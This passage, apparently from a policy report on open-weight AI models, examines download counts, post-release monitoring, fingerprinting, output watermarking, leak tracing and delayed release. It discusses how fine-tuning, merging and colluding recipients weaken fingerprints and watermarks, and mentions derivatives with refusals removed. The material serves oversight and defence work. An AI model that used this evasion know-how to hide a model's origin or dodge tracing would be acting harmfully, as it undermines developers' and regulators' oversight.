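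Platforms could do more to preserve licence terms. Xu and colleagues simulated two rules for models with missing licence information. The first rule has a model inherit its terms from its ancestors. Applying it to a quarter of the affected models didn't change the seven-step horizon, and applying it to half barely changed it, because many models have no ancestor with clear terms. The second rule requires every affected model to have a declared licence, and the platform treats the model as restricted if its terms can't be determined from anything upstream. Applying this rule to half of the affected models raised the average horizon to 8.5 steps, and applying it to three-quarters raised it to 19.8, although individual simulations at three-quarters ranged from 8 steps to more than 30.

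The second rule works partly by definition, because labelling every unclear model as restricted gives outsiders a label to read. But the label may be wrong, and some people who meant to share their work freely would find restrictions on it. Uploaders could correct that by declaring a licence themselves, which the rule is presumably meant to encourage. The rule would not stop someone from deliberately declaring the wrong licence or moving the files to a platform without such a rule.

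## What do download counts measure?

A download count measures requests for certain files on one platform, which can be very different from the number of people who have the model or use it. The platform records these requests even for copies of the model that have lost their sign-up requirement and licence. A developer can use the counts to see whether interest in a model is growing and how it compares with interest in other models. Unlike a sign-up list, the counts don't include names.

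### The file that Hugging Face counts

A model on Hugging Face may consist of dozens of files, because developers split large sets of weights into pieces and often offer several formats. If the platform counted every file, one person who downloaded a model in 30 pieces would be counted 30 times. According to the 2024 version of Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the platform avoids this by counting only requests for certain "query files". The default is config.json, a short text file that describes the model, but software libraries can choose other files. For the NeMo library, any file ending in .nemo counts.

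Every request for a query file adds one to the count, including HEAD requests, which retrieve details of a file without downloading it. A program can use a HEAD request to check whether its saved copy is up to date, so the count may rise without anyone downloading the weights.

Download counts can also omit real downloads. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher reported that Hugging Face did not count downloads made through a direct link or its own Python tool. The publisher got downloads to register by adding a dummy config.yaml. A reply in another thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, says the likely causes are that a page has no recognised query file or that a program fetches only the weights.

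GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, packs a whole model into one file, and Hugging Face counts each GGUF file downloaded as a separate download. Most people download one file from a model's page, but someone who downloads everything on a page with ten quantised versions adds ten to the count.

Repeated requests for a model also count separately. For datasets, Hugging Face counts everything that one IP address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Its rules for models describe no such window, and a five-minute window would still count each reload by a server that reloads a model every hour.

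The download count on a model's Hugging Face page covers roughly the last month, and programs can also request an all-time total. Organisations on paid plans get both figures for each of their models through Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. The all-time total should never fall, but *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* describes how a user who saved it daily found that it sometimes did. The user wondered whether Hugging Face was correcting old counts. Because of these drops, a developer that calculates daily downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next could get a negative number.

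### Errors in both directions

The table shows how far the official page's count can be from the number of people involved.

| What happens | What the official page records | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A software project loads the model every time it tests new code | A download per test | Perhaps nobody who uses the model |
| A server fetches the model each time it starts | A download per start | One operator |
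| A program checks whether its saved copy is current | A download | Someone who already has the model |
| A company copies the files to an internal server | One download | Possibly hundreds of staff |
| A cloud company stores the model and sells access to it | One download, or a few | Possibly thousands of customers |
| People get the model from a re-upload, another platform or a friend | Nothing | Any number of people |
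| A program fetches the weights but no query file | Nothing | At least one user |

As an example of the first error, Longpre and colleagues cite an automated test by the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models. The test downloads OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) think that automated downloads especially inflate the download counts for small models. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor are a newer source of automated traffic, and Hugging Face now publishes data on how often they call its platform.

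Other platforms, such as ModelScope, keep their own download counts. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has a library that shows how often people have "pulled" (downloaded) each model. These counts can't safely be added to Hugging Face's, because the platforms may handle repeated requests differently and a person who gets the same model from two of them is counted twice.

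Totals that developers announce are even harder to interpret. In August 2026 Alibaba said that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that this had taken six months. But *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, calls the same figure cumulative and says it covers all platforms. It puts Qwen's downloads from Hugging Face alone at about 2.045 billion so far in 2026. Outsiders would need to know the period, the platforms and the counting rules to compare Alibaba's total with another developer's.

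### A worked example

Suppose a model's official page records 1,000 downloads in a month. Automated systems account for 900 of them, and 100 different people account for the rest. One of those people runs a service with 50,000 customers. Somebody has also uploaded a quantised version, which records another 5,000 downloads. (All of these numbers are invented.)

The two pages show a total of 6,000 downloads, but we know of only 100 people who have the model. The 5,000 downloads of the quantised version could come from 5,000 new people or from one badly configured server. Even if we assume that the automated systems all belong to the original 100 people, the number of people who got the model from these two pages could be anywhere from 100 to 5,100. More may have received copies privately.

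The download total is no better as a measure of use. If the 50,000 customers are active and the other 99 people each use the model themselves, at least 50,099 people use it, and almost none of them downloaded it. The customers don't have the weights, but they matter a great deal when measuring how widely people rely on the model.

Changes in the count can also mislead. If the service closed, the model would lose 99.8% of its known users, but the official page could still record 1,000 downloads the next month. If the automated systems started saving the model locally, the count would fall by about 90% even though the model had lost no users.

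Better counting fixes only part of this. If the 900 automated downloads came from one server that restarted 30 times a day for 30 days, counting each user once a day would reduce those downloads to 30 and the official total to 130, fairly close to the 100 people who downloaded the model there. This method would still miss the 50,000 customers, and it couldn't show how many of the people behind the other 5,000 downloads were new.

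### How researchers correct the counts

Longpre and colleagues apply this daily rule to Hugging Face's internal logs. They also drop models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which leaves 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 1.55 billion downloads of one small text-processing model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, in seven months of 2026. That is about 70% of the total Longpre and colleagues count for all 851,000 models in five years. The AI Wire's article appears to be machine-written, so its numbers may be unreliable, and traffic has grown since 2025. But a gap this large suggests that most raw downloads of popular small models are repeats.

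The daily rule still counts a server that loads an obsolete model once a day, so Longpre and colleagues also use a filter that counts only downloads of models less than a year old. This works well for following new trends but hides older models that people still use. It can also count an old model as new. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in 2022 but ranks second among models created in the year to August 2025, presumably because people re-uploaded it after Runway withdrew the original. The filter seems a poor choice for studying misuse, since a model can cause harm for years after its release.

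Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026. For the earlier part of this period, they look for unusual days in each model's download history using a limit of 2.5 times the interquartile range. If the middle half of a model's daily counts falls between 800 and 1,200, that range is 400, and the usual way of applying this rule would flag any day above 2,200. The filter catches sudden spikes but not a server that downloads the model 900 times every day, because those downloads don't make any day's total unusual.

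They use this filter only up to July 2025, and from August they add raw monthly increases to the filtered total. They report that tracked downloads grew sixfold in a year, from 339 million to 2.04 billion, but the first figure is filtered and the second is partly unfiltered. They also give a total of over 3 billion for the same models and period. The filter probably accounts for the difference, though they don't explain it.

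The choice of correction can reverse a ranking. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen had 325.4 million downloads by September 2025, while DeepSeek had 128.2 million by January 2026. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues put DeepSeek ahead, with 9.6% of downloads to Qwen's 4.6%. The two studies cover different models and periods, but the daily rule probably matters too, because small models account for most of Qwen's downloads and automated systems load them repeatedly.

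Estimates of China's share vary just as much. It is 17.1% in Longpre and colleagues' data for recent models, 41% over a year in a spring review by Hugging Face (2026), and 56% of Lambert and Brand's cumulative total. Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and most independent uploaders, who account for much of the platform's traffic. Hugging Face's review also wrongly attributes 49.6% of all downloads on its own platform to the 200 most downloaded models. In Longpre and colleagues' paper, this is the share of 2,875 models, which they chose by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks.

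Few developers can apply the best of these corrections, because they can't see Hugging Face's internal logs. Even Longpre and colleagues' public dashboard relies on less precise public data.

### Comparing models of different sizes

Small models get far more downloads than large ones because they are cheaper to run and easier to build into other software. The AI Wire reports that models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion for 1%. A developer that has published a large model with worrying capabilities could wrongly conclude from its modest download count that few people were interested.

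Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM = the model's downloads t days after release ÷ the downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class after t days

A score above 1 means that a model has more downloads than the tenth-ranked model in its class. Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after a week, against a benchmark of 24,000 for its class, so it scored about 7. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after 180 days, while MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.16 to 0.78 within 90 days. The metric corrects for model size, but because it uses raw download counts, it doesn't correct for automated traffic or for copies that the counts miss.

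The early scores are useful because interest in open models often fades quickly. Hugging Face's spring review cites research finding that engagement usually peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A developer that waits for a quarterly report before warning users about a fault may miss the period when most people are trying the model.

### The leading families and their derivatives

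The table gives cumulative downloads from Lambert and Brand, and downloads and derivatives from the report that Hugging Face published in August 2026.

| Developer | Hugging Face downloads, November 2023 to February 2026 | Hugging Face downloads in 2026, to August | Derivatives on Hugging Face, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 942 million | 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Google | Not given | 418 million | 82,506 |
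| Meta | 476 million (Llama only) | 227 million | About 58,000 |

Constellation Research quotes the derivative figures. Meta's figure is an estimate based on the statement that Qwen has 2.6 times as many derivatives. The first two columns overlap by two months and probably cover different sets of models, so they shouldn't be added together. Even so, Qwen is almost certainly well ahead. Its lead over Llama grew from under 2 million in September 2025 to 466 million in March 2026, and the missing filter can't easily explain an increase that large.

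Qwen also leads in derivatives, but by less, with nine times as many downloads as Meta in 2026 and only 2.6 times as many derivatives. The third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, which publishes quantised versions and versions ready for fine-tuning. Unsloth ranks above Meta if we credit each derivative to its immediate parent, but much of its total goes to Qwen if we trace derivatives back to the original developer. Similarly, for some of their analyses, Longpre and colleagues credit every download of a modified model to the developer of its base model.

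Derivatives are somewhat better evidence of active use than downloads, because somebody has to make and publish them. The totals still depend on what counts as a derivative. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, or over 200,000 if it included every model that tagged Qwen. Alibaba's figure in August was over 300,000. Spam can also inflate the totals. Lambert and Brand excluded models with five or fewer downloads, but still attribute an apparent surge of Qwen derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam.

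They also exclude copies repackaged for local use, to avoid overstating the amount of fine-tuning. That makes sense for measuring how much new work people build on a model, but it is less useful to a developer that wants to know where its weights have gone. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen had published only 54. Other people uploaded the rest, and downloads of those copies don't appear on Qwen's own pages.

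Neither measure reliably shows how much a model is used. Llama's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, fell to zero in 2025, while Llama remained second in cumulative downloads. Lambert and Brand, however, argue that all the available usage data follow roughly the same trends as downloads.

### Using downloads to size a harm

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used download counts to study image generators fine-tuned to depict real individuals. On Civitai, a site where people share image models, it found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some depicted people who were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

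The researchers also checked 15,349 variants of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They classified 2,083 as deepfake models from their names and descriptions, and 96% of these targeted women. Many variants need only about 20 pictures of a person for training, and one tutorial advertised a time of 15 minutes.

Download counts can show that a problem is larger or smaller than the number of models suggests. Among the Flux variants on Hugging Face, those with names that advertised sexual content made up 3.4% of the models but 12.6% of monthly downloads, so demand for them was unusually high. On Civitai, deepfake models made up 35% of the Flux variants but only 21% of downloads.

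Hugging Face's download counts cover a month and Civitai's cover a model's lifetime, so the two aren't directly comparable. Flux deepfake models had about 76,000 downloads on Hugging Face and 722,000 on Civitai. Flux had been out for about five months, so if Hugging Face's monthly rate had been constant, its total would have been about 378,000, roughly half of Civitai's rather than a tenth.

The 14.9 million downloads are also not a count of users, victims or images. One person can download many models, several models can depict the same woman, and a downloaded model can produce thousands of images or none. Hawkins and colleagues note that the platforms can't provide statistics on the images because people generate them on their own computers. Their study leaves out privately shared models, so the researchers think they have found only part of the problem.

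The counts are still good enough to show that the practice is widespread, and the upload records show where a platform could intervene. Only 2,804 accounts uploaded the celebrity models, and one account uploaded 975 of them. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning such users to slow the supply of new models.

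## What can a developer learn about use once the weights are public?

Download counts don't show what people do with a model, and organisations other than the developer hold most of the evidence that does.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | Prompts, answers and accounts | Everyone who runs the model elsewhere | The developer |
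| Other companies that host the model | How much people use each model | Local use, and hosts that publish nothing | Each host |
| Telemetry in serving software | Active installations, and sometimes their models and hardware | Operators who turn off reporting | The software's maker |
| Internet scans | Model servers that answer strangers | Servers behind a firewall or a login | Security researchers and scanning companies |
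| Public derivatives | Modified versions that people upload | Private versions, and uploads that hide their parent | Hosting platforms |
| Incident and threat reports | Attacks and failures that somebody noticed and reported | Successful attacks that nobody noticed | Victims, security companies and incident databases |

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed how organisations monitor AI after launch. The US standards agency NIST published their report in March as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops from 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories:

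- whether the system still works as intended
- whether the service stays reliable
- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- whether it complies with the rules
- what large-scale effects it has.

NIST (2026) deliberately leaves out the diffusion of models, so it mostly concerns systems that an identifiable organisation runs, such as a bank's chatbot. Even for these systems, one participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The report lists some basic questions as unsettled, including how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones. Several of the obstacles it describes are worse for open weights, where the developer often doesn't know who is running the model.

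### Hosted use as a sample

A developer that sells API access to its published model can use its logs as a rough guide to what people do with downloaded copies. As in a staged release, the logs leave out people who avoid monitoring. A developer with no API may learn something from abuse of comparable models that other companies host. Rao and colleagues cite a related warning that results from Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in conversations with Claude, may not apply to other AI systems, which can have quite different users, applications and capabilities. The same caution applies to copies that people have downloaded and modified.

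API logs are better at revealing new kinds of misuse than at measuring how common they are. Trends in the logs can also mislead. Suppose a developer sees 200 phishing attempts a month before it publishes the weights and 50 a month afterwards (both numbers are invented). The other 150 may have stopped, or the people behind them may now be running the model on their own hardware, and the logs would look the same either way.

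Other hosts see the same kind of data for their own customers, but they often can't share it. Rao and colleagues cite research on two legal obstacles. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and promises to business customers may rule out sharing even when the law allows it. Outsiders usually get only totals. The request-routing service OpenRouter, for example, publishes rankings based on the amount of text each model processes. These figures are closer to actual use than downloads are, but they don't show how many people use a model. One coding agent that processes 10 million tokens (pieces of text) a day adds as much to the total as 10,000 people who use 1,000 tokens each.

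OpenRouter's rankings miss models that companies run on their own servers, so Llama's disappearance from the platform's traffic in 2025 doesn't show that businesses had stopped using it. A developer could ask hosts for better usage figures in return for technical support or early access. Z.AI could perhaps ask the largest cloud companies for these during the security review that GLM-5.3's licence requires.

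### Telemetry and server scans

Running a downloaded model requires serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests. Some of these programs send telemetry, or automatic reports about the installation, to the software's maker. A report might include the program's version, the type of hardware and the kind of model, but usually not users' prompts. The model's developer sees these reports only if the software's maker shares them.

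Operators can generally switch telemetry off in the serving program's settings. They can also block the outgoing connection or run the model on a machine with no internet access, and if the program is open source they can delete the reporting code. Hospitals, banks and criminals are more likely than hobbyists to do this, so the installations that still send data are not a representative sample. A developer can't solve the problem by building telemetry into the weights, because the serving program controls whether anything is sent.

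A scan can find model servers without their operators' cooperation. Programs that serve models typically listen for requests on a standard port, a numbered entry point on a computer. A scanner contacts that port on millions of internet addresses and records which ones reply as a model server would. If the operator hasn't set up a login, the server may also list its models. Exposed servers are also a risk, because strangers can use the model on someone else's hardware without leaving a record tied to their own accounts.

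Scan counts depend heavily on the method. Suppose 1,000 exposed servers each get a new internet address every week. A one-day scan would find 1,000 addresses, but a ten-week study that counted every address could report 10,000. Some servers may be decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers, and the most careful operators, including competent attackers, don't appear in scans. A scan can show that a model is installed but not whether anyone uses it, and the operator can give the model any name. Researchers could learn more by sending prompts to the servers, but using someone's computer without permission may be illegal.

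### Derivatives and incident reports

Public derivatives are easier to study because anyone can download and test them. A developer can search a hosting platform for models that list its model as their parent, then check whether they still refuse dangerous requests and whether their pages advertise harmful uses. Tse and colleagues describe work on a searchable atlas of public models and on methods for inferring a model's parent when its page doesn't name one. These would help because many uploads lack clear information about their ancestry. But the developer still wouldn't learn how many people use a version without refusals, or find versions that criminal groups keep private.

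Incident reports are the only source in the table that starts from harm. They come from victims, journalists, security companies, and AI providers that catch people misusing hosted models. A report is useful to the developer only if someone notices the harm, realises that AI was involved, identifies the model and reports it. If the chances of these four steps were 50%, 40%, 30% and 50% (all invented figures), only 3% of incidents would reach the developer with the right model named.

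The reports that do arrive are hard to combine. Rao and colleagues found that each incident database uses its own criteria and that the term "AI incident" has no clear definition. Participants in the workshops said that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage, and one didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. A rise in recorded incidents could therefore reflect more harm or just more news coverage. Sometimes the best evidence comes from users, as when Chinese military researchers described their Llama-based tool in a paper.

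### How a fingerprint identifies a model

A developer may find a service that seems to run its model under another name. If the service offers only an API, the developer can't compare the weights of the two models. Even with the weights, the comparison can fail to show whether one model was derived from the other. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how far various models' weights were from those of Llama 2 7B. Three models that weren't derived from Llama 2 had average distances between 115 and 145. Most of the derivatives were much closer, some with distances below 3, but one built for mathematics had a distance of 189, so no cut-off could separate the derivatives from the other models.

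A fingerprint gives the developer something more specific to look for:

1. Before publishing the model, the developer chooses secret prompts, called keys, and an unusual response for each.
2. It trains the model to give those responses.
3. Later, it sends the keys to the suspect model and counts how many of the responses match.
4. It declares the suspect a descendant if the share of matches reaches a threshold that it set in advance.

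*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) writes this test as

hits ÷ number of keys ≥ threshold

and stresses that passing it doesn't show that two models are identical. It shows that the suspect behaves like a member of the original model's family.

The 2024 paper used ten keys of seemingly random text, each paired with the same response, the Japanese word for "hedgehog". Adding them to a model with 13 billion parameters took less than a minute on one chip. The paper reported that fine-tuning erased none of the fingerprints across 11 language models.

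A host can easily tell random-looking keys from ordinary questions. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses natural-sounding keys, each with a response that is sensible but slightly unlikely, because learning such a response disturbs the model less than learning a random one. The researchers fitted 24,576 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B without a significant loss of performance. After they fine-tuned the model on a standard set of instructions, 77% of the fingerprints survived when they had inserted 1,024, and more than 60% when they had inserted 8,192. An older design with natural keys and random responses kept only 8.9% under the same training method. Dropping the steps in the new method that protected the model's general abilities raised survival from 77% to 97%, but lowered the model's benchmark score from 61.1 to 58.0.

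A developer needs many fingerprints partly because proving ownership may reveal the key. Nasery and colleagues advise assuming the worst case, in which a key becomes public and useless after one test. A developer with ten keys could run out after accusing a single host.

Fingerprints also survive ordinary fine-tuning more easily than they survive an opponent who expects the test. *iSeal* (2025) reports that the detection rates of earlier fingerprints fell to 0% when the suspect fully controlled the model and tried to defeat verification, while its own method achieved 100% in the same experiments. That is encouraging, but the earlier methods had also done well in their inventors' tests, and nobody can test against attacks that don't exist yet. Fingerprints are probably most useful against companies that have copied a model carelessly.

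### A separate mark for each recipient

A fingerprint shared by every copy can show that a leaked model came from the developer, but not who leaked it. To identify a recipient, the developer needs a different mark in each copy. *ZK-Trace* (2026), which concerns models that several parties train together, treats proving ownership, identifying a recipient and surviving modification as separate capabilities.

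Giving each recipient a differently marked copy suits an early stage of release, when the developer sends the weights to 20 research groups, much better than a public download, where everyone normally gets the same files. Storing a complete marked copy of GLM-5.3 for each of 1,000 recipients would take up about 1.5 million gigabytes without compression.

The simplest scheme gives each copy its own set of fingerprints. It works if one recipient acts alone, but recipients who pool their copies can make tracing much harder. Nasery and colleagues therefore let the sets overlap. The developer adds each fingerprint to each copy at random, with probability p. To trace a leak, the developer tries every fingerprint's key on the leaked model. For each key that works, the developer gives a point to every recipient whose copy contains that fingerprint, and then treats the recipient with the most points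 as the suspect.

Suppose there are 2,048 fingerprints and p is 0.243, the value Nasery and colleagues used. Each copy then contains about 498 fingerprints, so a recipient who leaks an unmodified copy scores about 498. An innocent recipient's copy has only about 24.3% of those same fingerprints, which gives a score of about 121. If fine-tuning erased 23% of the fingerprints at random, the scores would fall to about 383 and 93, which are still far apart.

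Because the sets of fingerprints overlap, recipients who collude still have some fingerprints in common, and these are hard for them to avoid. In simulations with 2,048 marked copies and three colluding recipients, the method almost always identified at least one of them once the total number of fingerprints exceeded 2,048, though it isn't designed to identify all three.

Larger groups of colluders are a much bigger problem. With K colluders, Nasery and colleagues' guarantee requires the number of fingerprints to grow in proportion to 2^K × K^(K+1), so going from three colluders to five multiplies it by about 770. The number of copies matters far less, because the number of fingerprints required grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies. They argue that large groups are unlikely because running K models for every request costs K times as much. That argument is good for commercial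 hosts but weaker for attackers who need only a few answers. They leave attacks that combine collusion with fine-tuning to future work.

Even a perfect trace shows only which copy was leaked, so the developer may still not know who leaked it. The named recipient may have been hacked, or one of its employees may have acted alone, as happened when Mistral's model leaked. Tracing also depends on a sign-up process that accurately records who received each copy.

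### Watermarks in the text a model writes

Unlike a fingerprint, which is for testing a model, an output watermark is for testing text, such as a suspicious article, when nobody knows which model wrote it. In one common method, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a new division at each position in the text. The model favours green tokens too slightly for readers to notice, but a detector with the key can count them.

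If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each position, ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. A text with 80 green tokens is therefore 4.9 standard deviations above average, which is very unlikely by chance if the tokens are independent.

A company that hosts a model can add this preference while the model is generating text. Someone who runs downloaded weights controls that step and can leave the watermark out, so the developer has to build the preference into the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways of doing this on Llama 2 7B. The table shows how much watermarked text each detector caught when it was set to flag 5% of text that had no watermark.

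| Version of the model | Watermarked text detected |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 81–99% |
| Quantised | 76–100% |
| Fully fine-tuned on maths problems | 12–69% |
| Fully fine-tuned on general web text | 10–29% |

The fine-tuning figures are for the longer of two training runs. The lowest, 10%, is barely above the detector's 5% false-positive rate. Quantisation does little damage to the watermark because it is meant to keep the model's behaviour almost the same. The maths result overstates how well the watermark survives, because the test used general news text and detection dropped further on maths. A watermark fades fastest in the subject a model is fine-tuned for, which is probably what people will use the model for.

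Later work has made watermarks more likely to survive merging. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) simulated a merge at each step of training. With one popular merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Merging matters because people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. But fine-tuning alone still cut detection in their tests from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. Their detector was stricter than the one in the earlier study, with a false-positive rate of 1%, so the results aren't directly comparable.

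### The risk of accusing the wrong person

Suppose a platform checks a million posts, 10,000 of which come from a fine-tuned version of a watermarked model. Its detector catches 20% of watermarked posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 2,000 posts correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so 83% of the accusations would be false. (The number of posts is invented, but the error rates are similar to those in Scharff and colleagues' tests.)

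The same weak watermark can be much more useful for checking a service. In 100 texts from a suspected host, a developer should expect about 20 flags if the host uses the fine-tuned model and about one if it doesn't. Provided the errors are independent, the developer can easily tell whether the host is using its model, even when it can't tell whether the model wrote a particular post.

Fingerprints can produce false matches too. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) notes that unrelated models sometimes give the same responses because they have similar architectures or learned from overlapping data. A higher threshold reduces false accusations but misses more real descendants. In Nasery and colleagues' scheme, the developer picks each response at random from k plausible candidates, so an unrelated model has at most a 1 in k chance of matching it. If the developer tries M keys and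 requires more than m matches, where m is above M/k, then

false-positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

With k = 3, as in the experiments, ten keys and a threshold of more than six matches, the formula only guarantees a false-positive rate below 24%. With 100 keys and a threshold of more than 60, the limit is about 1 in 1.5 million. Both thresholds require more than 60% of the keys to match, but an unrelated model is much less likely to reach that share by chance with 100 keys than with ten. A developer who tested 100,000 unrelated models with the longer list would expect fewer than 0.1 false accusations, compared with 1,000 from a test with a 1% false-positive rate.

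This formula accounts for coincidence but not for a dishonest developer, who could claim someone else's model by finding prompts that already produce odd responses and calling them its keys. The 2024 fingerprinting paper calls this overclaiming and suggests that preventing it might require a trusted third party. The third party could, for instance, hold the keys from before the model's release. Even a true match doesn't prove wrongdoing, because many licences allow people to modify and host the model.

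The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though a determined criminal can avoid leaving prints. According to the paper, the main barrier to adoption is likely to be getting model distribution platforms to build the techniques in. A platform that tested uploads could recognise some derivatives whose pages don't name a parent model. But it would need access to the keys, and every additional holder makes a leak more likely.

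### What the EU asks for after release

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. The duties are strictest for models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could do widespread harm. According to Tse and colleagues, the developer of an openly licensed model in this group must track serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections, in addition to the testing and incident reporting mentioned earlier.

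The duty to track incidents gives developers a reason to use the sources described above, but they can report only the incidents they hear about. Cybersecurity protections are also less useful after release, at least for the weights, because anyone can download them. These protections matter more during the earlier stages, when a theft would end the staged release.

Responsibility can also pass to a person or company that modifies a model, if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They become the provider of the modified version, with duties of their own. This makes sense for a company that builds a product on somebody else's weights, but it helps much less when an anonymous account uploads a version with its refusals removed, because a regulator would first have to find out who is behind the account. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who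 bears responsibility when people modify an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

### What a developer can do about misuse

The developer's quickest response is to warn people by emailing registered users, putting a notice on the model's page, and telling security agencies and other AI companies what to look for. The people most at risk may never have used the model, so a warning about phishing should also reach the banks whose customers are being targeted. The developer has to decide how much detail to include, because a full description of the misuse could help others copy it. Tse and colleagues recommend shared early-warning systems, which would let developers pass on the details without making them public.

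Publishing a corrected version works best for accidental harms, such as dangerous medical advice, because honest users have good reason to install it, while people misusing the model on purpose can keep the old version. But models fine-tuned from the original also inherit its flaws, and their makers would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version. If 60% of those makers did so and 60% of their users then installed the result (both numbers are invented), only 36% of the users of these models would get the fix.

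The developer can still make the old version less attractive. The UK AI Security Institute suggests withdrawing a harmful model, which can slow its spread, and releasing a safer replacement, which can make the original obsolete sooner. This works best if the new model is also better at ordinary tasks, since users otherwise have little reason to switch. The developer may therefore have to publish a more capable model to replace the harmful one.

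Asking hosts to act works better when the misuse depends on their services. Cloud companies can ban the users involved, and hosting platforms can delist derivatives made for abuse. Hosts may be more willing to cooperate when the evidence is strong, so it helps if the developer can show a strong fingerprint match or name the exact files.

The developer has the most control over its next release. If it learns that people fine-tuned its last model to write malware, it can fine-tune the next model the same way before release and measure how much that model helps with writing malware. Depending on the result, it could remove material from the training data, keep the model behind an API for longer or withhold the weights. To change the training data, it needs reports of misuse before training starts, which may be only a few months after the previous release.

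## How much can delay and restricted access reduce harm?

Keeping a model behind an API for longer reduces harm only if nobody else makes the same capability freely available in the meantime. The effective delay is the time between a model's launch and the day outsiders can run it, or something about as capable, on their own hardware. It is the shortest of three times:

effective delay = min(planned delay, time to a leak, time until someone else publishes a comparable model)

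According to Webster and Xu's *Kimi's Tightrope*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. The effective delay was therefore at most 11 days. When a developer plans a delay of several months, the time until a leak and the time until a competitor publishes matter much more. The developer can reduce the chance of a leak by giving fewer people access, but it can't control when a competitor publishes.

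### What the time buys

Security flaws are the clearest case for waiting, because defenders can fix them. Suppose defenders start patching on the day of the launch, and that the share of systems still unpatched after t days is

e^(−t/60)

After 14 days, 79% of systems are still unpatched, falling to 37% after 60 days and 14% after 120. If the number of attacks is proportional to the number of unpatched systems, these percentages are also the share of total harm that remains after a delay of each length, compared with publishing on the first day. The early days of a delay prevent the most harm, because 21% of systems are patched in the first two weeks and less than 4% between days 106 and 120.

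The 60 in the formula is an assumption, and the little evidence there is suggests that it is optimistic. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12.4% of the flaws it had disclosed to software maintainers. If the maintainers had known about the average flaw for 60 days (a guess), the share still unpatched after t days would be roughly e^(−t/455). A 14-day delay would then leave 97% of the flaws unpatched, and a 120-day delay would leave 77%. These estimates don't include the time users take to install each patch, but they may also miss patches that Anthropic hasn't heard about.

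A delay helps more against criminals who attack everyone than against someone with a particular target. Suppose an organisation has 50 systems, each with an independent 14% chance of being unpatched. The chance that all 50 are patched is less than one in 1,000, so a patient attacker will almost certainly find a way in.

The possibility of an early end makes long delays less valuable than they look. Suppose a leak would take 300 days on average and a comparable release 150 days, and that each is equally likely to happen on any day (all invented). Together they would end the delay after 100 days on average if the developer never published. With a planned delay of 120 days, the average effective delay is

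100 × (1 − e^(−120/100)) ≈ 70 days

Under the original patching curve, about 40% of systems would still be unpatched on average when the delay ended, compared with 14% if the delay had lasted the planned 120 days. Doubling the planned delay to 240 days would lower the average only to 38%.

Delaying a release only postpones harms that people can't use the extra time to defend against. If a developer holds back an image generator for three months, people can't use that model to make deepfakes during those months, but potential victims will be no better protected when it is released.

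Developers can also use a delay for testing. In August 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave their best-guess ratings of measures for managing open-weight risks, including staged deployment and know-your-customer checks. They considered training data curation and full-access audits among the most important measures. In a full-access audit, auditors can modify the model to estimate the worst harm it could do. Delaying release can give auditors time for this work, but by then the model has already been trained on its data.

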